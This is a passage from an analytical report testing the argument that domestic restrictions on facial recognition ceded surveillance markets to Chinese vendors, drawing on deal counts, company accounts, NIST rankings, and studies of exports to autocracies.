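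That check shows that unannounced American deals don't explain China's lead over everybody else, but not how China compares with the United States. If American firms had left one in nine of their deals unannounced, and Chinese firms none, counting those deals would make the two countries' totals in the main sample about equal. The gap in client countries would be harder to close, because the unannounced sales would have to include 26 countries with no announced American deal.

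Lists of deals probably also miss some exports. IPVM noted that Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its product range and sold it in virtually every country, partly through ordinary distributors and online shops. A police force that buys its cameras that way may never appear in a list of deals. Chinese vendors have also had a new reason to keep deals quiet since October 2019, when the US government began to put them on the Entity List for their role in Xinjiang. The net effect of these errors on the comparison is unknown.

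Some of the deals may also not involve facial recognition. The researchers called them "facial recognition AI" in the 2022 draft and "surveillance AI" in the 2025 version, with the same totals. Their examples include Bosch's security system for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, and an Israeli product that helped Brazil's federal police seize drug smugglers' assets. Because the data include private buyers, a country can be listed as an importer even if none of its police forces use facial recognition. Some deals from the earliest years may involve simple cameras, as several of Carnegie's original sources did, although the research assistants' checks should have removed many of these.

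### Whether China's exports came first

Beraja and colleagues plot the number of these deals in each year but do not print the yearly figures, so it is hard to say exactly how many came before San Francisco's vote in May 2019. They do report that more than half came after 2017.

If 55% of the deals date from 2018 to 2021 and were spread evenly over those years, about 64% of all the deals came before San Francisco's vote and 79% before IBM left the market in June 2020. These rough figures cover every exporter, so China's could differ, and they would be lower if sales were accelerating. The starting list also ended in 2019, which may have made later deals harder to find.

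The counts of countries are firmer evidence, because several people made them at the time:

| Evidence up to | Counted by | What they counted | Countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2018 | Freedom House | Users of Chinese AI surveillance, out of 65 studied | 18 |
| End of 2018 | Huawei | Its own safe city customers | More than 100 |
| April 2019 | Australian Strategic Policy Institute | Users of Chinese surveillance technology | 43 |
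| April 2019 | Carnegie Endowment | Buyers of Chinese AI surveillance, out of 90 studied | 54 |
| September 2019 | Feldstein | The same, out of 176 studied | 63 |
| September 2019 | CSIS | Countries with Huawei safe city agreements | 52 |
| 2019 | Greitens | Adopters of Chinese policing platforms since 2008 | At least 80 |
| 2021 | Beraja and colleagues | Buyers of Chinese surveillance AI among the 100 largest economies | 83 |
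| 2022 | Feldstein | Users of Chinese surveillance technology | More than 80 |

The Carnegie Endowment (2019) published its figure of 54 countries a month before San Francisco's vote. That is 86% of the 63 countries Feldstein reported that September, after the search had widened to nearly twice as many countries. CSIS found 73 Huawei safe city agreements in sources up to September 2019. It did not date them, but all came before the American companies withdrew in 2020, and few can have resulted from a ban that was at most four months old.

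Huawei's own figures suggest that its safe city business took off in the mid-2010s. According to Greitens, the company's 2018 annual report claimed more than 700 cities, about triple the number in its 2015 report. Huawei had an obvious interest in reporting a large number and refused to give her a list of the countries. She suspected that the true number lay between the company's claims and the lower counts of Western think tanks. Individual projects date from the same period. Kenya installed Huawei equipment in Nairobi and Mombasa in 2014, and in 2016 Marseille formed a partnership with ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, for a surveillance network that had nearly a thousand cameras in 2019.

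Most of the jump from 18 countries to 63 in little more than a year probably reflects wider searching. Freedom House found 18 users among the 65 countries it studied, and a year later Feldstein found 47 in the same countries. It is unlikely that 29 governments bought their first Chinese system within twelve months, so the table can't be used to measure how fast exports grew from one year to the next. It does show that Chinese vendors already had customers in dozens of countries before any American city restricted the technology, so restraint cannot explain how China got its lead.

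Defenders of the race argument can answer that a first sale can lead to more. A city that buys a command centre will need more cameras, software updates and maintenance for years, and other cities in the country may buy one too. Restraint might have made American firms too weak to compete for that later business. The counts of countries would not show this effect, because a country that goes from one Chinese system to fifty still counts once.

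Beraja and colleagues tested whether autocracies had turned to China because American firms refused to sell to them. Of the 23 American companies in their data, three (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced limits on such sales. The researchers date the first limits, Microsoft's, to 2018, so they repeated their analysis using only deals from 2017 or earlier. In the full data, American sales of surveillance AI leaned almost no more towards mature democracies than sales of other advanced products did. In the earlier deals, they leaned that way by 23 points. American firms were therefore selling relatively less to autocracies and weak democracies before the limits than over the whole period, the opposite of what one would expect if the limits had driven those buyers away.

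This is less reassuring than it could be, because more than half the deals drop out and Microsoft's pledge of June 2020 covered only American police departments, so it may not have limited the company's exports at all. One of the tables with results for China is probably wrong too. The estimates for China's deals up to 2017 are identical, to the third decimal, to those in another table that uses deals from every year but only from Carnegie's sources, and two different samples would almost never give identical numbers.

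IBM, the American company with the most customer countries in Feldstein's 2019 index, cancelled its whole video analytics programme in spring 2019, according to IPVM. If so, it left the market about a year before its June 2020 letter to Congress, which is often treated as the start of corporate restraint. It would also have left around the time of the first city ban, too early for that ban to have hurt its sales.

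Of Huawei's safe city surveillance agreements, 71% were in countries that Freedom House rated "partly free" or "not free", and 71% were in middle-income countries. CSIS's *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy* reports corresponding shares of 77% and 72% for Huawei's cloud computing and online government services. Both products sold mainly in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Huawei appears to have sold surveillance to the same kinds of governments that bought its other equipment. This suggests a broader cause for its growth, since American limits on face searches would not explain why governments bought its cloud services.

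### What has happened since 2021

A fair test of the race argument needs several years of data after the restrictions, but the main dataset covers only about eighteen months after the company moratoria. Those months fell during the pandemic, which Feldstein described as a boon for surveillance vendors everywhere. Dahua in particular used the demand for temperature scanners to expand abroad. A rise in Chinese exports in 2020 could therefore have had nothing to do with Amazon's moratorium or San Francisco's ban.

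The newest worldwide count is Feldstein's *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, which covers 179 countries and ends in March 2022. By then 97 countries had some form of AI surveillance, up from 75 in 2019. The increase reflects both new buyers and better information, and the later index also counts a fourth technology, automated monitoring of social media. Feldstein found more than 80 countries using Chinese surveillance technology, close to what Greitens had found two years earlier with a stricter definition, so his figure gives no clear sign of a surge after the American restrictions.

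Later evidence covers single regions. The Institute of Development Studies survey of 11 African countries confirms that Chinese firms hold a strong position there, but that position may not be new, since Kenya's Huawei equipment dates from 2014. Nobody has published a worldwide record of deals for 2022 to 2026, so China may have pulled further ahead in those years.

### The study nobody has done

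Even a complete record of deals would not by itself isolate the effect of domestic restraint. Chinese exports might have grown after 2019 because of cheaper cameras, the pandemic or new loans, and American exports might have fallen because of a strong dollar. A researcher would need to compare vendors that the restrictions hit hard with otherwise similar vendors that they barely touched. One way to do it is to estimate:

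Eᵥₜ = αᵥ + γ꜀ₜ + δ(Sᵥ × Afterₜ) + εᵥₜ

E is the number, or preferably the value, of contracts that vendor v wins abroad in year t. S is the share of the vendor's 2018 sales that came from police forces later covered by a ban. "After" is 1 once the bans are in force. α accounts for permanent differences between vendors, and γ for anything that affects all vendors from the same country in the same year, such as exchange rates or a change in trade policy. A clearly negative δ would mean that vendors more dependent on police forces covered by the bans lost more business abroad than other vendors from the same country, as the race argument predicts.

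If bans damaged the reputation of every American vendor equally, the damage would be included in γ rather than δ. Comparing American vendors with vendors from countries without restrictions could capture some of that damage, but it would also capture the effects of every other difference between the two groups.

To test the fourth link, the researcher would also need records of individual tenders, including the losing bids. If exposed American vendors bid less often after 2019, the researcher could use these records to see whether the contracts they didn't bid on went mostly to Chinese firms or to firms from Germany, Japan and Israel. Without the losing bids, if a Chinese firm won a contract in Nairobi, the researcher could not tell whether an American firm had come second or never bid.

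No such study appears to exist. The closest is Sun and Trefler's *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation* (2026), which tests whether AI raises foreign demand for digital services and whether discriminatory limits on moving data across borders make the AI less effective. The rules it studies govern data crossing borders, not what police may do at home.

Part of the reason may be that vendors seldom publish their sales by customer. The effect may also be too small to detect. American firms made 211 deals in the main sample over 14 years, or about 15 a year. The local bans removed at most about 3% of American police demand by the generous estimate above. If exports fell by the same proportion, the United States would lose roughly one deal every two years. Chance alone would typically move a yearly total of 15 up or down by about four. Even a loss five times as large would be only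 about two deals a year. To detect it, researchers would need many more deals or much better data on each vendor.

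## How vendors fared after the restrictions began

Nobody has compared vendors that lost police customers with vendors that did not, but company accounts, government contracts and accuracy tests allow a rougher check. If Western restraint ceded ground to Chinese firms, Western vendors should have weakened after 2019 and Chinese vendors should have gained, especially abroad. The Chinese camera maker Hikvision nearly doubled its foreign sales between 2018 and 2025, but its growth abroad has slowed since the restrictions began. China's face recognition specialists have mostly lost money.

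### Hikvision and Dahua

Hikvision and Dahua are listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange and publish accounts every quarter. Both sell ordinary cameras, recorders, alarms and industrial robots as well as facial recognition, so their revenue is a better measure of the companies' strength than of their surveillance AI exports.

| Year | Hikvision, total (billion yuan) | Hikvision, overseas | Dahua, total |
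| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 49.8 | about 14 | 23.7 |
| 2019 | 57.7 | about 16 | 26.1 |
| 2020 | 63.5 | about 18 | 26.5 |
| 2021 | 81.4 | 18.9 | 32.8 |
| 2022 | 83.2 | 22.0 | 30.6 |
| 2023 | 89.3 | 24.0 | 32.2 |
| 2024 | 92.5 | 26.0 | 32.2 |
| 2025 | 92.5 | 27.2 | 22.9 (nine months) |
| 2026 | 46.8 (six months) | 12.9 (six months) | 25.1 (nine months) |

Through 2020, the overseas column covers everything Hikvision sold abroad. From 2021 it covers only the core security business, excluding newer lines such as robots and data storage, so it slightly understates the growth.

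The race argument predicts that Chinese vendors would grow faster abroad after 2019, as American competitors weakened. Hikvision's foreign sales had grown by about 30% in 2017 and 16% in 2018, before any American city had banned anything. They grew 16% in 2022, then 9%, 8% and 5% in the next three years. Part of the 9% came from the exchange rate, because the yuan lost about 5% against the dollar between 2022 and 2023. In dollars, the growth was less than 4%. A company of this size could hardly have kept growing by 30% a year, so the slowdown does not prove that restraint had no effect. But the accounts contain no surge in foreign sales that only restraint could explain.

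After a flat 2025, Hikvision's total revenue rose 12% in the first half of 2026, and its overseas core business rose 5.8% to 12.9 billion yuan, according to Yicai's *海康威视上半年净利润增近四成 全年营收有望破千亿* (2026). Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and 时代财经's *大华股份净利小幅下滑，海康威视狂赚要分红50亿* (2026) reports that Hikvision raised the prices of its video products by 8 to 15% at the end of February.

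Dahua depends more on foreign buyers. They accounted for 8.1 billion yuan, or 48% of its sales, in the first half of 2026, up from a little over a third in 2018. According to Dahua Technology's *2026 Third Quarter Report* (2026), revenue for the first nine months rose 9.6% to 25.1 billion yuan. Net profit fell 17.9%, but the previous year had included a large gain from selling a subsidiary. Excluding one-off items, profit rose 5.5%.

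The larger change took place inside China. Hikvision's domestic security sales, calculated by subtracting overseas sales and newer businesses from the total, fell from about 50 billion yuan in 2021 to about 40 billion in 2025. Sales in the division that serves police and city governments fell from about 19 billion yuan in 2021 to 13.5 billion in 2024. Hikvision's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists cuts in public spending and real estate investment among the company's main risks. Chinese local governments had paid for much of their spending by selling land to developers. When the property market slumped, their income from land sales dropped from 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 to 4.9 trillion in 2024. Many were also so deep in debt that in November 2024 Beijing announced a 10 trillion yuan programme to refinance their debts.

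Hikvision's exports kept rising although Chinese demand for surveillance fell, which is hard to reconcile with the home-market effect, the theory that ties exports to demand at home. Perhaps the effect works with a long delay, because vendors retain what they learned in the boom years. Or perhaps a company with idle factories and salespeople tries harder to sell abroad. The economist Pol Antràs and three colleagues found this among Spanish manufacturers after 2008. The firms whose home sales fell most increased their exports more than others did, and the researchers estimated that this explained about half of Spain's export growth from 2009 to 2013.

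If Western vendors behave like Spanish manufacturers, a vendor that lost police customers in California would have competed harder in Nairobi, at least for a few years, which is the opposite of the third link in the race argument.

The small amount of sales lost to the bans makes it even harder to blame them for Hikvision's lead. Hikvision spent 11.75 billion yuan ($1.65 billion) on research and development in 2025. By the generous estimate in the section on what the restrictions stopped, local American bans cost all vendors together at most $20 million a year, or 1.2% of Hikvision's research spending. Even if American vendors had kept all those sales and spent all the money on research, they would not have noticeably closed the gap.

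### The Chinese algorithm firms

SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk became known for face recognition, and Chinese journalists used to call them the "four AI dragons." If Western restraint had opened a market for Chinese algorithms, these firms would have been the obvious candidates to supply it.

| Firm | Attempts to list on a stock exchange | Reported losses | Later direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
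| SenseTime | Hong Kong, December 2021, after a delay | 17.2 billion yuan in 2021; 4.3 billion in 2024 | Generative AI, about 64% of revenue in 2024 |
| Megvii | Hong Kong, 2019, lapsed; Shanghai, 2021, withdrawn in November 2024 | 3.4 billion yuan in 2018 | Driver assistance, warehouse robots |
| Yitu | Shanghai, 2020, withdrawn in 2021 | More than 7 billion yuan from 2017 to mid-2020 | AI chips |
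| CloudWalk | Shanghai, May 2022 | About 0.7 billion yuan in 2024 | Language models |

The largest of these losses look worse than they were, because much of SenseTime's came from an accounting charge that grew as early investors' shares rose in value. But the firms' sales were weak. In 2022, SenseTime's revenue from city contracts and CloudWalk's total revenue both fell by about half. In 2024, CloudWalk's loss exceeded its revenue.

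American sanctions explain some of this. Megvii had applied to list in Hong Kong less than two months before the US government put it on the Entity List, and the application lapsed the following February. SenseTime had to postpone its share sale when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, and listed about three weeks later with mostly Chinese backers. But the four companies were already losing money before the sanctions, and their main customers included the local governments that cut orders from Hikvision.

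Competition from other Chinese firms also hurt them. Hikvision, Dahua and Huawei wrote their own face recognition software and sold it inside their cameras and command centres. Foreign buyers who wanted a whole system had little reason to license an algorithm separately. So, judging by their accounts, the firms that benefited most from police contracts in China did not turn that advantage into lasting business abroad.

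### Who took the police work

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had so few police customers that they left rivals very little business to take. Most American police forces that used facial recognition already relied on Idemia of France, NEC of Japan, Cognitec of Germany or Rank One Computing (ROC) of Colorado, and continued to do so after June 2020. They often bought the software through a reseller such as DataWorks Plus.

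Clearview AI grew fastest. In January 2020 the company said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had begun using its search tool in the previous year, and by 2021 it claimed about 3,100. Both figures include free trials, so they overstate the number of paying customers. Clearview's sales also weren't simply business that the three big companies had given up, since none of them offered a search of billions of pictures from the internet.

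No public record shows an American police force replacing Amazon's or IBM's software with a Chinese algorithm. But in 2021 TechCrunch and the trade publication IPVM found that at least 100 American counties, towns and cities had bought surveillance equipment from the Chinese companies Hikvision or Dahua, in some cases after federal agencies could no longer do so. The biggest order they found came from Fayette County, Georgia, which spent $490,000 on Hikvision thermal cameras to check pupils' temperatures. None of these purchases replaced anything that Amazon, IBM or Microsoft had stopped selling.

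Federal agencies have chosen similar suppliers. In *CBP tests walk-through facial recognition for long-elusive land-border biometric exit*, Kimery (2026) reported in October that Customs and Border Protection is testing face matching for people leaving the United States on foot, with systems from NEC and two American companies, Paravision and AiFi.

### Contracts and revenue outside China

The accounts of the big Western and Japanese vendors reveal little about facial recognition, because it is a small part of what they sell. NEC's revenue rose from 2.9 trillion yen in the year to March 2019 to 3.4 trillion in the year to March 2025, mostly from IT services and telecoms. Revenue at Thales of France grew from €15.9 billion in 2018 to €20.6 billion in 2024, more because of European rearmament than biometrics. Thales did expand in biometrics as the American bans began, completing its €4.8 billion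 purchase of Gemalto, a maker of smart cards and biometric systems, in April 2019.

Idemia belongs mainly to the private equity firm Advent and does not publish full accounts, so its contracts are a better guide to how it has fared. In 2020 the EU chose Idemia and the French IT company Sopra Steria to build a system that matches the faces and fingerprints of foreign travellers, in a deal worth up to €302 million. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) says its customers include 600 government, state and federal agencies. The EU contract alone is worth about as much as the sales that vendors could have lost to American city bans over fifteen years. The EU awarded it while preparing to restrict live face recognition by police.

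Clearview has faced more legal limits than any other American vendor. Besides settling in Illinois, it left Canada in July 2020 during an investigation by privacy regulators, and data protection authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have each fined it €20 million or more. In early 2025 Forbes reported that its recurring revenue was about $16 million a year. Clearview lost foreign business because of privacy laws in the countries where it was selling, not because of American restraint. Chinese firms offering a similar database would have faced the same laws.

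Clearview's largest known federal contract is with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The agency wanted the software to identify victims and offenders in child sexual exploitation cases, as well as people who assault officers, according to the federal spending database USAspending (2025). 404 Media's *ICE Spends Millions on Clearview AI Facial Recognition* points out that the second purpose is unusual. Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* notes that civil liberties groups objected to such contracts being awarded without competition or public debate.

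ROC comes closest to a pure test case among American face recognition vendors, because it sells mainly to governments and must now publish accounts. ROC (2026) reported that its revenue grew 24% in 2025, and the company listed on Nasdaq in February 2026. It blamed a poor first quarter of 2026 on the government shutdown of late 2025. Revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter to $5.1 million, according to OpenCapital's *Rank One Computing ROC Q2 2026 earnings* (2026), though analysts had expected $6.2 million.

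ROC then won several federal awards. Roic AI, a financial data site, lists a five-year contract for a biometric identification system. SamSearch (2026), which tracks government contracts, describes research on analysing images and video for the military. The largest award is from the Justice Department, which is buying face recognition and video analysis for criminal investigations (Burt, 2026, *Second US federal biometrics contract win of 2026 for ROC*).

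| Vendor | Buyer | Date | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearview | ICE | September 2025 | $3.75 million committed, up to $9.2 million | USAspending |
| ROC | US government, biometric identification | 2026 | $5.1 million over five years | Roic AI |
| ROC | Department of War, research | August 2026 | $4.9 million | SamSearch |
| ROC | Justice Department, digital evidence | September 2026 | Could exceed $64 million | Burt |

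If the Justice Department spends the full amount, this one contract will be worth more than the sales that local bans could have cost the whole industry over three years. For American vendors as a group, federal demand has mattered more than the decisions of San Francisco or Boston.

A defender of the race argument could point out that ROC is still small. At the 2025 exchange rate, Hikvision takes in $5.1 million about every three and a half hours. That comparison is partly unfair, since ROC sells software and Hikvision sells mostly hardware. But the size of its best-known specialist would matter to a country that wanted its own firms to compete for safe city contracts. The city bans can't be the main reason ROC is small, because they covered only about 3% of the population. A more likely reason is that American police never bought surveillance on anything like the Chinese scale.

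### Accuracy

A vendor can lose contracts for reasons unrelated to its product, such as a rival offering the buyer a cheap loan. Accuracy is therefore a useful second measure, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested it regularly for years. NIST runs the algorithms that developers submit on photographs the developers have not seen. Chinese firms may take part, even those on the Entity List. A 2019 bill in Congress would have barred them, but it did not become law.

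For one-to-many search, NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) uses two error rates:

- The false negative identification rate is the share of searches that miss a person who is in the database.
- The false positive identification rate is the share of searches that return somebody when the person is not in the database.

Both depend on the threshold. With the threshold at zero, the algorithm always returns its best candidates for a detective to look through, which NIST calls investigation. With a higher threshold, it returns only strong matches, which NIST calls identification. A camera watching a crowd needs the higher threshold, because otherwise every passer-by would set off an alert.

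Chinese developers have sometimes dominated these rankings. In August 2020, Biometric Update's *Rank One says latest NIST test results show its consistent face biometrics* reported that seven of the top ten submissions came from China. Biometric Update's *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* listed Deep Glint of Beijing first and Dahua third. One of the seven was the Beijing arm of the Japanese company Canon, so at most six were Chinese-owned. More importantly, the moratoria did not put the Chinese developers ahead, because the big American companies had stopped selling to police only two months before.

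The August 2020 list also ranked one-to-one matching, which few restrictions target. In one-to-many search, the leading vendors have changed several times. In September 2019, Microsoft and NEC came first in several categories, and Yitu and SenseTime were at or near the top in some tests (Biometric Update's *Cognitec reports biometric identification success in NIST facial recognition testing*). By April 2022, SenseTime and CloudWalk led, followed by Paravision and Idemia (Biometric Update's *Top performing developers steady in updated NIST facial recognition 1:N test results*). Taken alone, the April 2022 ranking could be read as evidence for the race argument.

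Ten months later Idemia had the best result on the largest mugshot test, and Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported that Idemia, CloudWalk, SenseTime, NEC and Paravision held the top twelve places between them. In July 2024 ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* named six strong performers, of which only SenseTime was Chinese.

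In August 2026 Idemia announced that it ranked first in most one-to-many scenarios, including searches of 12 million mugshots. Its errors in matching border photographs to visa pictures had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that a little-known American developer, TrueSight Laboratories, climbed to the top of the rankings a month later. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported that the leaders in one-to-one matching have changed as well.

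So Western vendors had at least caught up in one-to-many search by 2026, although the race argument would have predicted the opposite over the previous six years. The rankings can't establish why, because vendors choose when to submit a new algorithm, and SenseTime and CloudWalk may have put less effort into facial recognition as they turned to generative AI. Some Chinese developers probably still score very well. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* reported in August 2025 that ROC said it had beaten its Western competitors, and the word "Western" suggests that some non-Western ones were ahead.

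Paravision offers a small test of whether privacy enforcement ruins a developer. It grew out of Ever, a photo storage app that had trained face recognition on its users' pictures. In January 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, made the company agree to delete the pictures and any algorithms it had developed with them. Fifteen months later Paravision was third in NIST's one-to-many ranking. The company said its newest algorithm had not used the app's data. If so, the order probably did it little harm, but the company had found other training data good enough to compete with SenseTime's.

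The accuracy gaps between the best algorithms have also become too small to decide many contracts. Idemia's best mugshot result in 2023 was a 99.88% success rate, or 12 people missed in 10,000 searches. An algorithm with half the error rate would miss six, and a police chief is likely to care more about price, cameras and maintenance than about that difference. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes vendors competing on other qualities, such as scale and the matching of faces in profile. Mugshots are also much easier to match than street footage, where the error rates of all algorithms rise.

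### When the West shut Chinese vendors out

The results so far suggest that domestic restraint did little harm to American vendors. But the United States and its allies were excluding Chinese suppliers in the same years, which could have hidden some of the damage.

| Date | Government | Measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2018 | United States | Section 889 of the defence act for 2019 bars federal agencies from buying Hikvision and Dahua cameras, starting a year later |
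| October 2019 | United States | The Entity List restricts American supplies to Hikvision, Dahua, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu |
| August 2020 | United States | The second part of Section 889 bars agencies from hiring contractors that use the equipment |
| November 2022 | United States | The FCC stops approving new models |
| November 2022 | Britain | Ministries must stop installing cameras from companies subject to China's intelligence law at sensitive sites |
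| February 2023 | Australia | The government begins removing Chinese cameras from official buildings |
| June 2025 | Canada | The government orders Hikvision to close its Canadian business |

The Entity List, an export control, only makes components harder for a Chinese vendor to get. The other measures take away customers, some of whom then buy from Western firms.

A company's accounts combine all these effects in one number:

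change in sales = effect of restraint + effect of exclusion + effect of everything else

Suppose an American vendor's yearly sales rose by $15 million after 2019. Two very different histories could have produced that figure:

| | If restraint did little harm | If restraint did great harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police customers lost to bans | −$3 million | −$15 million |
| Orders from buyers who dropped Hikvision | +$8 million | +$20 million |
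| Ordinary growth | +$10 million | +$10 million |
| Change in sales | +$15 million | +$15 million |

Vendors' accounts alone cannot separate the effects of the two policies. More years of data would not help, because both policies are still in force. There is also no clean baseline, since Congress passed Section 889 nine months before San Francisco's vote. Chinese vendors' accounts are just as ambiguous. Hikvision may have lost sales in America, gained some from weakened American rivals, and pushed harder into Africa because its customers at home had run out of money.

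The problem is worst for camera makers. Hikvision and Dahua sold many cameras in the United States before 2019, so their rivals had a lot to gain from their removal. Motorola Solutions, an American supplier of police radios that also makes cameras, increased its sales of video and access control from about $0.9 billion in 2020 to $1.5 billion in 2022, partly by buying other companies. Dahua abandoned the American market, agreeing in early 2024 to sell its subsidiary there to the Taiwanese company Foxlink for just $15 million.

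The problem is smaller for companies that sell algorithms to police. Chinese firms had almost no such business in the United States, so barring them sent few customers to Clearview, Idemia or ROC. The exclusion of Chinese firms may have given ROC a selling point. The company called itself "Western-friendly" in 2020, and its chief executive was still stressing sovereignty in *ROC looks beyond biometrics with unified Vision AI strategy* (Singal, 2026). But federal spending on immigration and criminal investigation explains more of these vendors' recent growth than the absence of Chinese competitors does.

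### Markets that excluded nobody

In a country that neither restricted facial recognition nor barred Chinese suppliers, vendors from anywhere can bid for the same contract. Exclusion cannot directly decide who wins there, though it can still matter indirectly, for instance if the Entity List makes Hikvision's products worse. The race argument is mainly about these markets.

Of the vendors, Hikvision has done best in developing countries. China Galaxy Securities' *经营质量显著改善，AI 大模型规模化落地* (2026), a broker's note, reports that the company's sales there grew rapidly in 2025. Its total overseas sales grew only 4.7% that year, so sales in richer countries must have grown very slowly or fallen. For example, if developing countries made up half of overseas sales and grew by 12%, sales in the rest would have shrunk by about 2.6%.

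ChinaTechNews similarly concludes in *Hikvision Fortifies IoT Security Protocols as Western Sanctions Pressure Global Surveillance Giant* (2026) that Western bans have forced Hikvision to rely on domestic government contracts and non-Western markets. The company's accounts support the claim about non-Western markets better than the one about government contracts, since its sales to the Chinese public sector fell for three years in a row before recovering slightly in 2026.

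The race argument, exclusion and the slump in China could each explain the growth in developing countries. A company that loses customers in Britain and America, for instance, has good reason to look for others elsewhere. According to the broker's note, Hikvision's sales of door-entry systems, alarms and commercial displays were growing quickly abroad. San Francisco's ban on face searches gave American police no reason to buy fewer alarms or shop displays, so restraint can hardly have helped Hikvision sell those.

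Better data on these markets could show which vendors lost business when Chinese firms won it. Japanese vendors such as NEC faced no bans on police use at home. If American vendors had lost ground in Brazil or Kenya after 2019 while NEC held its position, that would suggest a cause specific to the United States, possibly restraint. If NEC had lost ground too, cheaper Chinese products or Chinese loans would be the more likely cause. Neither NEC nor its American competitors publish face recognition sales by country, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

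Britain comes closest to a natural test in a rich country, because it let Chinese vendors compete freely until November 2022 and has never banned police from using facial recognition. Chinese companies won the market for cameras, where price matters most. The campaign group Big Brother Watch found in early 2022 that almost three-quarters of local councils had Hikvision or Dahua cameras. Japanese and German companies won the market for police algorithms, with the London and South Wales forces using NEC's software for live facial recognition and the national police database using Cognitec's. The withdrawal of IBM, Amazon and Microsoft in 2020 did not change this division. However, British buyers chose their cameras and software separately. A city that buys both in one package, with a loan attached, may well end up with a Chinese algorithm too.

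## Whether surveillance exports bring political influence

The last step in the race argument is that surveillance exports bring political influence. If Beijing gets only revenue from Chinese vendors' contracts, the West has lost only money. People who warn of Chinese influence usually mean one of three things. Beijing might gain leverage, the ability to make a buyer's government change a vote or a policy. The systems might spread repressive practice by helping other governments watch their citizens as China does. Or Chinese firms might come to control technical standards, so that other companies' products have to fit theirs. These can occur separately. For example, Uganda's police could use Huawei cameras against protesters while its diplomats ignored Beijing's wishes.

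### Who buys, and when

The best evidence on repressive practice comes from Beraja and colleagues, who compared buyers by their Polity score, a rating of political institutions. A country scoring 7 or more counts as a mature democracy, and the rest are autocracies and weak democracies. They used the same kind of equation as for China's comparative advantage, but estimated it for each seller separately and looked at the type of buyer:

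trade = β₀ + β₁(low) + β₂(AI) + β₃(low × AI) + controls + error

"Low" is 1 if the buyer scores below 7. β₃ measures how much more a seller's surveillance AI sales are skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies than its sales of other advanced products are.

| | China as seller | United States as seller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average deals per mature democracy | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Average deals per autocracy or weak democracy | 2.2 | 0.8 |
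| Lean towards autocracies and weak democracies (β₃, in percentage points) | +22.2 (10.3) | −1.5 (7.7) |
| Change in election quality that goes with more purchases in years of unrest | −0.56 (0.21) | −0.67 (0.36) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. China's lean could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 42 points. A direct comparison of the two sellers found a gap of 32 points with a standard error of 10, which is stronger evidence. China's other advanced products showed no such lean, and no other exporter's surveillance AI leaned as far.

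The averages show that American firms sold mostly to mature democracies, but those countries are richer and buy more of everything. The model accounts for this.

The researchers then asked when these governments buy from China:

tradeⱼₜ = β₀ + Σ βₕ unrestⱼ,ₜ₊ₕ + αₜ + γⱼ + error

*trade* is 1 if country j bought Chinese surveillance AI in year t, and h runs from two years before to two years after. The γ and α terms again remove permanent differences between countries and changes common to all of them, so the equation compares a country's years of higher unrest with its own calmer years. When unrest was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a purchase that year rose by 7.3 percentage points, or by more than 9 points after adjusting for each country's trend. That is a large effect, since the average autocracy or weak democracy in the main sample made only 2.2 such purchases in 14 years.

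The 7.3-point rise is also uncertain. Its standard error is 4.1 points, so the simplest version of the estimate passes only a lenient statistical test. Purchases were also 2.4 points less likely the year after unrest, and the statistical evidence for this drop is about as strong as for the rise. Some governments may have brought forward purchases they would have made anyway.

Beraja and colleagues found no such rise in purchases from the United States, or in mature democracies' purchases from China. Chinese arms sales to autocracies and weak democracies followed the same pattern as surveillance AI, but Chinese investment in their infrastructure did not.

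### Why the coincidence proves little about cause

The purchases also coincided with worse elections. The researchers built an index of election quality from questions such as whether the opposition could run, whether the media were biased and whether the vote was peaceful. They compared each country's average for 2005–2007 with its average at the end of the 2010s. Among 46 autocracies and weak democracies, buying one standard deviation more Chinese surveillance AI in years of unrest was associated with a 0.56 larger fall in the index. That is about four-fifths of the gap between mature democracies, which average 0.3 on the index, and the other countries, which average −0.4. Mature democracies that bought Chinese systems showed no consistent decline.

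Cameras alone are unlikely to explain a fall that large. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the purchases and the worse elections are "joint outcomes" of governments seeking more control.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 20 of 40 governments plan a crackdown, and 15 of them buy cameras, as do 5 of the other 20. All the planners, and only the planners, then rig the next election, whether or not they have cameras. Fifteen of the 20 buyers have rigged an election, against 5 of the 20 non-buyers, so the cameras appear to encourage rigging even though they had no effect. The Chinese arms sales are consistent with this explanation, because a government preparing for a crackdown would want both weapons and cameras.

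The researchers also counted how many of these countries later became consolidated democracies. Of the 21 that had bought more than the median amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one did, compared with five of the other 23. If purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11% of the time.

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a study of Huawei's technology transfers to Africa, makes a stronger causal claim. One of its three methods compares each country before and after a transfer, controlling for changes that affected all countries in the same year. The study finds that the transfers' effect on digital surveillance and targeted repression depends on a country's existing institutions. *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*, Stanford CDDRL's summary of the research, explains that courts, legislators, journalists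 and protest movements can restrain a democratic government, while autocrats face fewer such limits and can more readily use the technology for repression. Autocracies received 81% of Huawei's African transfers.

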